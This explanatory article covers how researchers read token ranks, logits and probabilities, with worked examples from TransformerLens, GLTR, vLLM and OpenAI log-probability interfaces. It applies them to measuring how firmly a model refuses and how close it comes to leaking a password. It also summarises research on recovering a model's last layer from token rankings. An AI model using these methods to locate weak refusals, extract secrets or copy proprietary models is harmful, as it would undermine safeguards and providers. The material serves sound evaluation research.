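# Reading a language model's answer through token ranks and probabilities

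## How an answer is broken down token by token

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A chat assistant uses such a model to build its answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, but only one is added to the answer and the rest, usually tens of thousands, are dropped. Researchers can recover the dropped tokens. In a breakdown of the answer, they print the score, probability and rank of each token in it, along with the tokens that scored highest at the same step. AI safety researchers use this breakdown to see how firmly a model refuses a request, or how close it comes to revealing something it was instructed to keep secret.

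### Tokens, logits and probabilities

An answer is made up of tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The space before a word usually belongs to the word's token, so " road" and "road" are separate entries in the vocabulary. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an open-source library that researchers use to study the insides of language models, describes tokens as a compromise between accepting any text and having a fixed vocabulary. A model's developers collect strings of characters that occur often, and a program called a tokeniser cuts every text into those strings by a fixed rule.

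In *Logits in Causal Language Models*, a Calvin University class notebook, students feed the phrase "This weekend I plan to" to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The phrase is five tokens long, so the model returns a grid of 5 rows by 50,257 columns. Each row corresponds to one token of the phrase and holds a score for every token that could come directly after it. To see how the sentence might continue, a student needs only the last row, which holds the scores for the first token after the phrase.

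These raw scores are logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and alone it means little. The softmax function turns all the logits at one position into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1, which gives the next-token distribution. For the weekend phrase, the distribution is flat, and the top three tokens are " go" (5.79%), " take" (5.30%) and " attend" (3.86%). For "To be or not to", "be" gets 96.4% of the probability and the second most likely token, "become", gets 0.44%.

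Two consequences of the formula matter for everything that follows. All tokens at a position share the same denominator, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the absolute size of a logit has no fixed meaning.

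Software often reports a token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability, instead of the probability. A log-probability of 0 corresponds to 100%, and every smaller probability gives a negative number. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the token "Art" has a log-probability of −0.028, or 97.23%, and "Sports" has −4.278, or 1.39%. Log-probabilities are convenient because adding them across successive tokens gives the log-probability of the whole string.

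The simplest number is a token's rank, its position when the vocabulary is sorted from highest score to lowest. TransformerLens counts from 0, so the highest-scoring token has rank 0.

To write text, a program must choose one token from the distribution. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before a random draw, it may divide all logits by a number called the temperature; a higher value flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next position.

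### What test_prompt does

A researcher can get a token-by-token breakdown without writing the code for it by calling `test_prompt`, a function in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.utils` module. It takes a model, a prompt and an answer. The researcher supplies the answer, so the model may never have written it.

The function tokenises the prompt and the answer. A setting controls whether it puts a beginning-of-text marker before the prompt. GPT-2 was not trained with this marker at the start of texts, but the tutorial's author finds that the model often behaves more stably with it. The function also adds a space before the answer if there isn't one already, because without the space it would score a different token.

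The function then joins the prompt and answer and runs the model over the whole string. Each row of scores is for the next token, so the function reads an answer token's scores from the row of the token before it. The first answer token's scores are in the row of the last prompt token, the second's are in the row of the first answer token, and so on. Every answer token is therefore scored with the correct earlier answer tokens in place, even those the model would have been unlikely to produce itself. An answer that the experimenter supplies in this way is called a forced answer. It lets a researcher score a sentence the model has never generated, but each number is conditional on the tokens before it. A high probability for the third token shows that it fits after the first two, but not whether the model would have produced those two.

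At each answer position, the function applies softmax, sorts the vocabulary and prints the answer token's rank, logit and probability. Below that, it prints the highest-scoring tokens at that position, ten by default, each with its logit and probability. The last line lists the ranks of all answer tokens. The function only prints these values, so a researcher who wants to use them in further calculations has to get them from the model directly.

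When the answer is instead a list of candidates, the function compares them only at the next token, using the first token of each and ignoring the rest. Two candidate refusals that both begin with " I" would therefore receive the same reading, even if the rest of their text differed. To compare them as whole sentences, a researcher has to run each one as a separate answer.

### The elephant and the road

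The documentation's own example uses tiny-stories-1M, a very small model. The prompt is "Why did the elephant cross the" and the answer " road". With the opening marker the prompt comes to seven tokens, so the scores for " road", the eighth, stand in the row of the final " the". The answer has rank 2, and the ten alternatives are these:

| Rank | Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | " ground" | 14.51 | 4.59% |
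| 1 | " tree" | 14.41 | 4.18% |
| 2 | " road" | 14.24 | 3.51% |
| 3 | " car" | 14.22 | 3.45% |
| 4 | " river" | 13.92 | 2.55% |
| 5 | " street" | 13.79 | 2.25% |
| 6 | " k" | 13.77 | 2.21% |
| 7 | " hill" | 13.75 | 2.16% |
| 8 | " swing" | 13.64 | 1.92% |
| 9 | " park" | 13.46 | 1.61% |

The logit of " road" is 0.27 below that of " ground", so by the ratio formula " ground" should be exp(0.27) ≈ 1.31 times as likely. The printed probabilities agree: 4.59 divided by 3.51 is also 1.31. This calculation uses only the two tokens' logits. Converting the logit of " road", 14.24, into its probability of 3.51% requires the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary, because the denominator includes every one, and the printout shows only ten.

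Those ten hold about 28% of the total. The remaining 72% lies on tokens that the printout omits, and since none of them can exceed the 1.61% of " park", there must be at least 45 of them. Seeing only the top of the list might therefore lead a reader to underestimate how many candidates the model has. If a program drew the next token at random from this distribution, " road" would come up about 35 times in 1,000. With greedy decoding it would never come up, and the transcript would not show that it ranked third, not far behind the first.

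In the tutorial, by contrast, the smallest version of GPT-2 is confident in its answer to the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...". The correct token, " Mary", has rank 0, a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%. The next most likely token, " the", has a probability of 4.67%, and the ten printed tokens together account for about 90%. The logit for the wrong name, " John", is 2.74 lower than the logit for " Mary", which makes " John" about 15 times less likely.

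A single reading like this is weak evidence for a general claim, and the tutorial acknowledges that a careful study would average over a range of prompts. It then tests eight variants of the sentence. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name averages 3.55, which the tutorial converts to a probability roughly 33 times higher for the right name. The individual differences range from 1.72 to 5.77, or probability ratios from about 6 to about 320, although the sentences differ in little more than the names and the object that changes hands.

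### From coloured text to standard output

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) brought this kind of reading to a wider public with a tool for spotting machine-written text. It relies on the observation that text generators mostly pick words from the top of the distribution, while people also choose lower-ranked words. The tool runs any text through a language model as if it were a forced answer and colours each word by rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for everything below. A second colouring shows the ratio of a word's probability to that of the favourite at its position, the same ratio as the one between " road" and " ground". The tool also gives the same information as a breakdown, in a different layout. When a user moves the mouse over a word, a box shows the top five predictions with their probabilities, and the rank and probability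 of the word that actually follows.

One model can score text that another wrote. Gehrmann and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 to score text from the largest, and found that human writers used words outside the scoring model's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the generators did. They also tested whether ranks or average probability better separated human from generated text. A classifier that used the rank colours reached an AUROC of 0.87, meaning that it would put a random pair of texts, one human and one generated, in the right order 87% of the time. One that used the average probability reached 0.71, but this figure varied so much between test sets (plus or minus 0.25) that the comparison only suggests that ranks work better.

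Thirty-five students then used the tool, and their accuracy at telling real from generated passages rose from 54% to 72%. Every student worked first without the colours and then with them, after a short tutorial, so practice may account for some of the gain. The generated passages also came from 2019 models, so the figures may not apply to newer ones. The tool's lasting contribution was its display, which let people read a model's scores without knowing how to compute them.

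The same numbers have since become routine output. TransformerLens prints them for interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its results. vLLM, software for running models as a service, gives a log-probability and a rank for tokens in the prompt as well as generated ones, so it can be used for forced answers. The first token of the prompt has no value because nothing precedes it. vLLM's ranks start at 1, so " road" would have rank 3 there. Commercial interfaces return log-probabilities too. OpenAI's offered up to five alternatives per position at the end of 2023. The maximum is now 20, according to OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, though not every model supports every setting. The same interface lets a developer add a number to the logit of a chosen token before the draw. In the elephant example, adding 0.27 to the logit of " road" would make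 it as likely as " ground".

Token-by-token breakdowns are now used in teaching. In an exercise from Calvin University (2026), students have a chat model write a three-sentence story and click on its tokens to see the probability distribution at each one. They look for a position where one option has a probability above 90% and another where several options are about equally likely. Then they force an unlikely token early in the story and see how the story continues.

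### Why refusals and leaks invite this reading

For most questions put to a chat assistant, the text of the answer matters more than the alternatives. When a model refuses a request or keeps a secret, people worry that it could have done otherwise. Suppose a model declines two requests in identical words. In the first case, the token that opens the refusal has a probability of 99.9%. In the second, it has 55%, and a token that usually opens a helpful answer has 40%. If the responses were randomly sampled many times, the second request would often get a different opening, while the first almost never would.

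The same comparison works for leaks. If a model is told to withhold a password and does, the transcript shows only that it succeeded. A researcher who knows the password can supply it as a forced answer and check whether its first token ranked second or nine-thousandth at the point where the model declined.

Sampling could in principle reveal the same thing, but slowly. An opening with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 answers, whereas running the model once over the forced text gives that probability directly. The probability shows how likely the opening was even when the model's actual answer began differently.

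## What rank, logit and probability each show and hide

A token's rank, logit and probability can give different impressions of how close it came to appearing. One password may rank near the top of the list but have almost no chance of appearing, while another, dozens of places down the list in a different conversation, is ten times as likely to appear. A researcher has to pick the measure that fits the question. The numbers also depend on things that have little to do with refusing or leaking, such as the temperature, a space before a word, or the exact position where the researcher reads the scores.

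### Logits, ranks and probabilities

As the ratio formula showed, a logit means something only beside another logit from the same position. Taking logarithms turns softmax into a subtraction:

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The last term is the same for every token at the position, so it cancels when you subtract one token's log-probability from another's. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. A difference of 0.69 means one token is twice as likely as the other, 2.30 means it is ten times as likely, and 4.61 means it is a hundred times as likely.

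This arithmetic fails between positions because the shared term changes. In the earlier examples, " Mary" had a logit of 18.09 and " road" had a logit of 14.24. At a single position, that difference of 3.85 would make " Mary" 47 times as likely, but the printed probabilities, 70.07% and 3.51%, differ by a factor of only 20. A reader can recover the shared term from any printed line by subtracting the log-probability from the logit, which gives 18.45 for the " Mary" position and 17.59 for the " road" position. The two readings also come from different models, whose logits have no common zero.

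To compare one token with all the others combined, researchers use the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which keeps differences visible when p is near 0 or 1. A rise from 99% to 99.99% is less than one percentage point, but it makes all the other tokens combined a hundred times less likely and raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 9.2. Statisticians call the log-odds "the logit of p", which can be confusing because the logit in a breakdown is a raw score.

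Rank shows the order of the tokens but not how far apart they are. A token with rank r has r other tokens at least as likely, so its probability is at most 1/(r+1), which is 25% for rank 3 and about 2.4% for rank 40. Rank sets no useful lower limit, so a token with rank 1 might have a probability of 49% or of one in a billion.

Probability shows the size of the gaps between tokens, but each token's probability also depends on how many others share the total. Suppose a model is almost certain to refuse, and "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" each have a 30% probability of being the opening token. A reader who looked at only one of them would think the refusal was weak. The three probabilities can be added to give 90% because only one token can fill the position. Ranks can't be added this way, and logits must be exponentiated first.

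### Entropy and the gap between the top two

Entropy and the gap between the top two tokens describe the whole position. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

It is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln n when n tokens share it equally, so exp(H) can be read as an equivalent number of equally likely options. The gap is the difference between the two highest logits. The four positions in this table are invented:

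| Position | Probabilities | Gap in logits | Entropy | Equivalent options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 34%, 33%, then 33 tokens at 1% | 0.03 | 2.25 | 9.5 |
| Near certainty | 98%, then 20 tokens at 0.1% | 6.89 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| Coin toss | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Leader in a crowd | 40%, then 600 tokens at 0.1% | 5.99 | 4.51 | 91 |

The top token has rank 0 in all four rows, and greedy decoding would produce it every time except in the coin toss, where the software has to break the tie. A transcript or a list of ranks therefore doesn't show which row is a near tie and which is a near certainty, but either the top token's probability or the gap does.

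The last two rows show that low entropy and a large gap don't always occur together. At the coin toss, entropy is low because only two continuations are possible, but neither is favoured. With the leader in a crowd, the top token is 400 times as likely as any single rival, but the model would still produce something else in 60% of random draws. Judged by the gap, that position is almost as firm as the near certainty. Whether it is that firm depends on what the tokens mean, which none of these measures takes into account. If the top token begins a refusal, for example, the refusal is firm only if the 600 rivals are also ways of refusing rather than ways of complying.

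### Two secrets

Comparing ranks can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing probabilities when we judge how close a model came to leaking a secret. Suppose a model should keep a one-token password secret in two invented conversations. In the first, a refusal token has a probability of 99.8%, and the password ranks third with 0.04%. In the second, the distribution is flat. The top token has 5%, the 39 tokens above the password together have 60%, and the password ranks 40th with 0.4%.

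The password in the flat distribution is ten times as likely to be sampled as the one behind the firm refusal (1 draw in 250 versus 1 in 2,500), although the one behind the firm refusal looks closer to leaking by rank. The logit differences agree with the probabilities here, because the password's logit is 2.53 below the top token's in the flat distribution and 7.82 below it in the firm refusal.

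A token's probability shows how often it would come up in random draws, and its rank shows whether greedy decoding would produce it, which happens only at rank 0. The difference between its logit and the top token's shows how much extra score would bring the two level. Logit differences also suit comparisons of the same two tokens before and after a change to the prompt or the model, because other tokens' logits do not affect them. Entropy helps show how many plausible next tokens there were at that point, which no single token's score can show.

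### Temperature and sampling filters

Temperature divides every logit, and therefore the difference between any two logits. If one token is R times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is R^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. Halving the temperature squares the ratio, and doubling the temperature takes its square root. Temperature changes logits and probabilities but not ranks, because the order of the tokens stays the same.

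Lowering the temperature suppresses unlikely tokens much faster than it separates two nearly tied ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the near tie of 34% and 33% becomes 50.7% and 47.8%, and the 33 tokens that had 1% each drop to 1.4% in total. Raising the temperature has a less predictable effect, because it depends on tokens that the breakdown doesn't list. Converting a listed probability to another temperature therefore requires the full distribution. In the firm refusal example, the refusal token is 2,495 times as likely as the password at temperature 1 and 50 times as likely at temperature 2. The password's own probability at temperature 2 could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.9%, depending on which tokens hold the unassigned 0.16%. The higher figure applies if the tokens at ranks 1 and 2 hold all of it. The lower one applies if those two have barely more than the password's 0.04% each and 50,000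 other tokens share the remaining 0.08% equally, in which case the refusal token would fall from 99.8% to about 14%.

Generation software often also trims the distribution. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.logits_utils module* documents the usual filters. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability, such as 90%. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the elephant example, the ten printed tokens hold 28.43% of the probability, so a top-k filter of 10 would raise " road" from 3.51% to 12.3% without changing the model.

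A top-k filter of 10 keeps the password at rank 3, still with about 1 chance in 2,500, and removes the one at rank 40. A top-p filter of 90% removes the password at rank 3, because the refusal token's probability alone exceeds 90%, and slightly raises the probability of the one at rank 40, to 0.44%. A reported leak probability is therefore incomplete without the sampling settings.

Some programs also penalise tokens that have already appeared. A frequency penalty grows with the number of times a token has occurred. A repetition penalty, as TransformerLens implements it, divides a positive logit by the penalty value and multiplies a negative one by it. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it does change the effect of this penalty. With a penalty of 1.2, a logit of 14.24 drops to 11.87, which makes the token almost 11 times less likely relative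 to an unpenalised token. If every logit at that position were 14 lower, the token's logit would drop only from 0.24 to 0.20, making it about 4% less likely relative to the same unpenalised token.

A reader needs to know whether the software recorded its numbers before or after adjusting the model's output for sampling. vLLM's current version, V1, returns raw log-probabilities by default. It computes them before applying temperature, penalties or filters, so they do not match the probabilities used to draw the token. The `--logprobs-mode` setting selects raw or processed values, as either log-probabilities or logits. Processed values include every adjustment, including top-k and top-p. Raw values are usually better for questions about the model, and they stay comparable between experiments with different settings. Processed values are the right choice for calculating how often a deployed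 system would produce a token under its actual settings.

### Choosing the right token

TransformerLens counts ranks from 0 and vLLM counts from 1, which matters most at the top of the list. A token with rank 1 is the second most likely in a TransformerLens breakdown but the most likely in vLLM's output. A researcher who mixes results from both could report a leak when the token was only the second most likely.

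Spelling causes subtler errors. "Sorry", " Sorry", "sorry" and " sorry" can be four separate vocabulary entries, each with its own score, and a tokeniser may split a rare word or an unusual capitalisation into several pieces. By default, the function `test_prompt` puts a space before the answer, which suits a prompt that stops mid-sentence, like the one about the elephant. But a chat template usually ends with a special token or a line break, so the first word of the reply has no space before it. The function would then score " I" where the model is about to produce "I", and a very firm refusal could look improbable. According to the TransformerLens documentation, users can decide whether to switch this setting off.

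Another library, nnterp, avoids the choice by adding probabilities together. According to its *Advanced Features* page, its prompt tool takes a list of target words and sums the probabilities of their first tokens with and without a leading space. The page's example uses the prompt "The capital of France (not England or Spain) is" and tracks the wrong answers London and Madrid. Depending on the tokeniser, the tool might add the probabilities of " London", "Lon", " Mad" and "Ma". This catches spellings that a single token's probability would miss, but it also counts other words that start the same way, since "Ma" could lead to "Maybe" or "Many". If a secret begins with a common fragment, the sum could look like a leak when there is none. Scoring the full word as a forced answer shows whether the rest of it would follow.

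### Choosing the right position

Chat models learn from conversations in which special tokens mark each turn. If a researcher leaves out this chat template, the model receives the request as ordinary text, and the likeliest next token may continue the user's sentence. The ranks, logits and probabilities still look normal. But if the alternative tokens would continue a sentence rather than begin a reply, the template is probably missing or incomplete.

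Even with the correct template, the first token a model generates may not be part of its reply. Many recent models first write out their reasoning in a block that opens with a special token. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) encountered this problem in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, when they compared two methods of training Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, to keep a password. To measure how much each method had changed the model on ordinary prompts, they calculated the KL divergence between its next-token distributions before and after training. KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

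| Where they measured | Their own method | Direct training against leaks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token that opens the thinking block | 0.0064 | 0.95 | 149 |
| First token of the reply, thinking switched off | 1.35 | 2.44 | 1.8 |

The paper's method seems to have barely changed the model at the opening token, but at the first token of the reply it changed the model more than half as much as direct training did. The original model opens the thinking block with a probability of 0.999, so a method that preserves this behavior scores well at the opening token whatever it does to the reply.

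The large ratio did reflect a large difference between the methods when thinking was switched on. Schwarzer and Niekum also had the trained models answer 16 ordinary prompts in that mode. The models trained with their method closed the thinking block and gave a normal reply to between 14 and 16 of the prompts, depending on the training run, compared with 0 to 9 for the directly trained models and 15 for the original model. But the reading at the opening token was a poor guide to how far the reply itself had moved.

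The divergence varied even more within a single method when they used a gentler version of their training on prompts marked as toxic. It was 0.00004 at the thinking block's opening token and 0.052 at the reply's first token, about 1,300 times as large. In their earliest runs on such prompts, they applied a penalty meant to keep the model close to the original at the thinking block's opening token, and both methods ruined the models' replies. When they applied the penalty at the reply's first token, the models answered normally. These later runs also used the gentler training, so the penalty's position may account for only part of the improvement.

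Shortening long prompts can also remove part of the template. For the comparison in the table, the training program shortened prompts to 512 tokens by cutting them from the right, which removed the end of the template from 30 of the 256. When Schwarzer and Niekum measured at the reply's first token, they obtained 1.35 and 2.44 by cutting from the left. Cutting from the right, as the program had, lowered the readings by about a fifth, to 1.02 and 2.01.

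### Rounding

Computers store logits with limited precision, and rounding can change which of two close tokens ranks higher. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. The logits of " road" (14.24) and " car" (14.22) would both round to 14.25, and their ranks would then depend on how the sorting program breaks ties. The same prompt may also return slightly different logits each time, because servers process many requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects the result because the hardware rounds after each addition. These shifts hardly matter for a token at 98%, but in the near tie of 34% and 33%, where the logits differ by only 0.03, they could swap the top two tokens and change the whole answer under greedy decoding.

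In the common 32-bit format, a probability below about 10⁻⁴⁵ is rounded to zero, and taking its logarithm then gives minus infinity. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum did so, which let them measure a drop in probability of as much as 83 orders of magnitude during training. The natural logarithm of 10⁻⁸³ is about −191, which the same format can hold.

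### What a commercial interface returns

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can get every token's score at every position. *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, gives the software's default limit as 20 log-probabilities per position. The operator can raise this limit up to the size of the vocabulary, but the software then runs much more slowly. Users of a commercial interface get only the scores the provider chooses to return.

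The token data OpenAI provides varies between its models. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes a newer interface in which developers have to request log-probabilities. Each output token then comes with its text, bytes, log-probability and a list of alternatives. The interface doesn't return logits, but little is lost, because the difference between two log-probabilities at a position equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

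Whether a model returns log-probabilities depends on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much it works through a problem before answering. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to its autumn 2026 models, instructs developers to remove every request for log-probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that value, but GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the family, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so outside researchers cannot obtain log-probabilities for the latter two. Where log-probabilities are available, they describe an answer given without reasoning, which may differ from the answer the same model gives after reasoning.

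The models have not always behaved as documented. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several GPT-5 models with the reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requesting two or more alternatives from 5.2 or 5.4 caused a server error. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun returning 20 alternatives, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The original GPT-5 models returned only a message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. These are a few users' trials of a changing service, so a researcher should test the exact model before planning a study around it.

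Older models without a reasoning mode are an alternative while they remain available. OpenAI still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with no shutdown date, but says it will shut down GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat a published breakdown of those three models.

A limit of 20 alternatives affects some measures more than others. The password at rank 3 would be on the list, but the one at rank 40 would be missing, even though it is ten times as likely. A researcher would know only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed. The limit also leaves entropy uncertain. In the "leader in a crowd" example, the top 20 tokens hold 41.9% of the probability. Depending on how the rest is spread over a vocabulary of 50,000, the entropy could be between 4.5 and 7.1, which is equivalent to between 91 and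 about 1,200 equally likely options.

### Why providers hold the numbers back

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that access to token probabilities has become increasingly rare. They presume that providers want to prevent attackers from using the probabilities to reconstruct a hidden prompt or copy part of the model.

Copying is possible because of the way a model produces its logits. Its last layer is a table of numbers W with one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary and d columns, where d is the width of the model's internal state. At each position the model multiplies this table by a list h of d numbers:

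ℓ = Wh

Olmo 3 8B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a width of 4,096. Its logits cannot vary freely, because only 4,096 numbers determine all 100,352 of them. Someone who collects enough sets of logits can work out the width and recover the last layer, up to a change of coordinates.

Finlayson and colleagues show that token rankings alone can reveal a model's width and an approximation of its last layer, although many had assumed that hiding the probabilities would prevent this. They treated each full ranking from Pythia 70M, a small open model, as a list of numbers and applied the same algebra that earlier attacks had applied to logits. The approximation improved as they added rankings. Their proof assumes that the model's internal states follow a bell curve, which held only roughly when they checked, and that all tokens' logits vary by about the same amount, which held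 well. The attack still worked on real text, though less well than on idealised data. An interface that lets customers ban tokens can also expose rankings without printing them, because banning the top token brings up the next one.

Rankings can identify a model too. A vocabulary of v tokens can be ordered in v! ways, but a table of width d can produce only a tiny share of them. Even for a toy table with seven tokens and a width of three, Finlayson and colleagues count only 352 possible orders out of 5,040. They also took 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M and trained a copy of the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The copy could not have produced any of the 100 rankings. Storing the weights at lower precision had the same effect. A full ranking therefore works as a signature. The top of a breakdown isn't necessarily as fragile, because these tests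 concern the exact order of some 50,000 tokens, most of them with negligible probability. If someone publishes what they claim are a company's stolen weights, full rankings from the company's interface can show whether the claim is false. Constructing a different last layer with the same set of possible rankings is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for doing it.

A provider can limit the risk by showing only the top of the ranking. For Pythia 70M, Finlayson and colleagues find that a list of between roughly 370 and 16,000 tokens is long enough to identify the model but too short to reveal its last layer. Larger models need longer lists. The first 2,480 places of a ranking from Olmo 3 8B were also possible for the version trained to follow instructions, and only the next place distinguished the two. The paper suggests a cautious limit equal to the model's width,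 which would be 4,096 tokens for Olmo 3 8B. A safety researcher with such a list could find the passwords at rank 3 and rank 40, but could not tell that the lower one was ten times as likely to appear.

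## The probability of a whole answer

Most passwords and nearly all refusals take more than one token, so a researcher usually needs the probability of a whole string. A breakdown of a forced answer already contains it. Each token's probability takes the earlier tokens as given, so the probabilities multiply:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the answer's tokens. The formula is exact whether or not the tokens are independent.

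### A secret in three tokens

Suppose a model's instructions contain the password "marigold", which its tokeniser cuts into three pieces. A researcher supplies the password as the start of the reply and gets these invented readings:

| Token | Rank | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mar" | 6 | 0.02 | −3.912 |
| "ig" | 0 | 0.97 | −0.030 |
| "old" | 0 | 0.99 | −0.010 |

The product is 0.0192, so at temperature 1 and without sampling filters the model would open its reply with the password about 1.9% of the time. The log-probabilities add up to about −3.95, and the first token accounts for 99% of that total.

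Some software instead reports an average per token. The geometric mean of the three probabilities, which is the cube root of their product, is about 27%. A reader who mistook this average for the chance of a leak would overestimate that chance fourteenfold.

The ranks can mislead in the same way. `test_prompt` would end its printout with the ranks 6, 0 and 0. The two zeros show only that the model can finish the secret once the researcher has supplied "mar", either by copying it from its instructions or, since this password is an ordinary word, by completing the spelling. The probability that the model would begin the secret itself is 0.02, so the zeros can make it look closer to leaking the secret than it is.

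The improbable token can come after the first token. The opening "The password is" might be quite likely, because a refusal can start that way too ("The password is confidential"). In the reply "The password is marigold", the big drop in probability would then come at the fourth word.

### Adding up the wordings

That longer reply also leaks the password, but the 1.9% doesn't include it. Two different complete replies can't both occur, so their probabilities add. If "marigold" has a probability of 1.9%, "The password is marigold" 0.8% and "It's marigold" 0.3%, the chance of a leak in one of these forms is 3.0%.

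The sum is valid only if none of the strings is the beginning of another. Suppose the opening "I can't" has a probability of 60% and "I can't help" has 45%. Every reply that starts with the longer string also starts with the shorter one, so the 60% already includes the 45%, and adding them would give an impossible 105%. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) prove in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the total can't exceed 100% when no string begins another. In one version of the proof, they extend each string in every possible way to the length of the longest. A string's probability equals the total for its extensions, extensions of different strings never coincide, and all strings of that length together have a probability of 100%.

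The condition rarely fails for ready-made answer choices. Wiegreffe and colleagues found at most 24 violations in 1,140 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Refusals violate it easily because many of them share an opening. To avoid this, a researcher can either add the token that ends the model's turn to each string, so that the sum covers exact, complete replies, or score only the shortest opening in each group of refusals that begin the same way.

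Nobody can list every way of refusing, but the list's total probability limits how much it can miss. If a set of refusal phrases that meets the condition has a total probability of 97%, all other replies, including any unlisted refusals, together have 3%.

### Competing wordings

Different wordings of the same answer split its probability, as the refusal openings "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" did in the earlier example. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the choices are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model assigns probability to every possible string, including "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. The more probability "Bathtub" gets, the less remains for "Whirlpool bath", which may then be less probable than a wrong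 answer.

As a remedy, they divided each choice's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "? the answer is:". A rare phrase has a low probability after both prompts, so the division largely cancels the effect of its rarity and shows how much the question raised its probability.

They also reversed a test of cause and effect. The original test measured how likely "it was 3 AM" is after "The bar closed because", and the reversed test measured how likely "the bar closed" is after "It was 3 AM so". In the reversed test, the model scores the same string after every choice, so different wordings don't compete for probability. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the second was about 55 times less likely, although it explains the closure equally well. In the reversed order, "the bar closed"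 had a log-probability of about −12 with either time.

Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason plain probability did worse than their ratio. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly than the example does. If competition had lowered the accuracy of plain probability, the reversal should have raised it. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3, accuracy rose for four, fell for three and stayed the same for one. The reversed sentences are less natural, though, which may have hidden some of the gain.

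In *Revealing the Unwritten*, Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2023) could not reproduce another of the examples, in which GPT-3 gave "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A." as the most populous nation in North America. GPT-2 and a 3-billion-parameter model both gave "U.S. of A." the higher probability. But the researchers had listed both answers in the prompt, which makes an unusual wording more likely.

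Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to put an upper limit on the effect of competition without knowing the synonyms. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, which leaves 10% for everything else. Even if that 10% all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 45%, still less than 55%. Competition therefore can't change the winner if the unlisted probability is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. The same check works for refusals. If the listed refusals have 60% and the listed ways of complying have 25%, the remaining 15% can't make compliance the likelier outcome.

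They then tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt showed the choices and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. But for two models without instruction training, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, accuracy tended to fall as the probability on the listed choices rose.

### Correcting for length

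A product can't grow as an answer gets longer, because no factor exceeds 1. Researchers who compare answers of different lengths therefore often adjust the score. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used program for testing language models, describes four options on its blog. This table applies them to "marigold", assuming that the password would have a probability of 0.002% without the instructions that contain it:

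| Score | "marigold" | What it corrects | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the string | 1.9% | Nothing | Comparisons favour short answers |
| Average per token | 27% | Length in tokens | Result depends on the tokeniser |
| Average per byte | 61% | Length of the written text | Long, predictable endings raise it |
| Ratio to a neutral prompt | 960 | Rarity of the wording | Answers that are common anyway score low |

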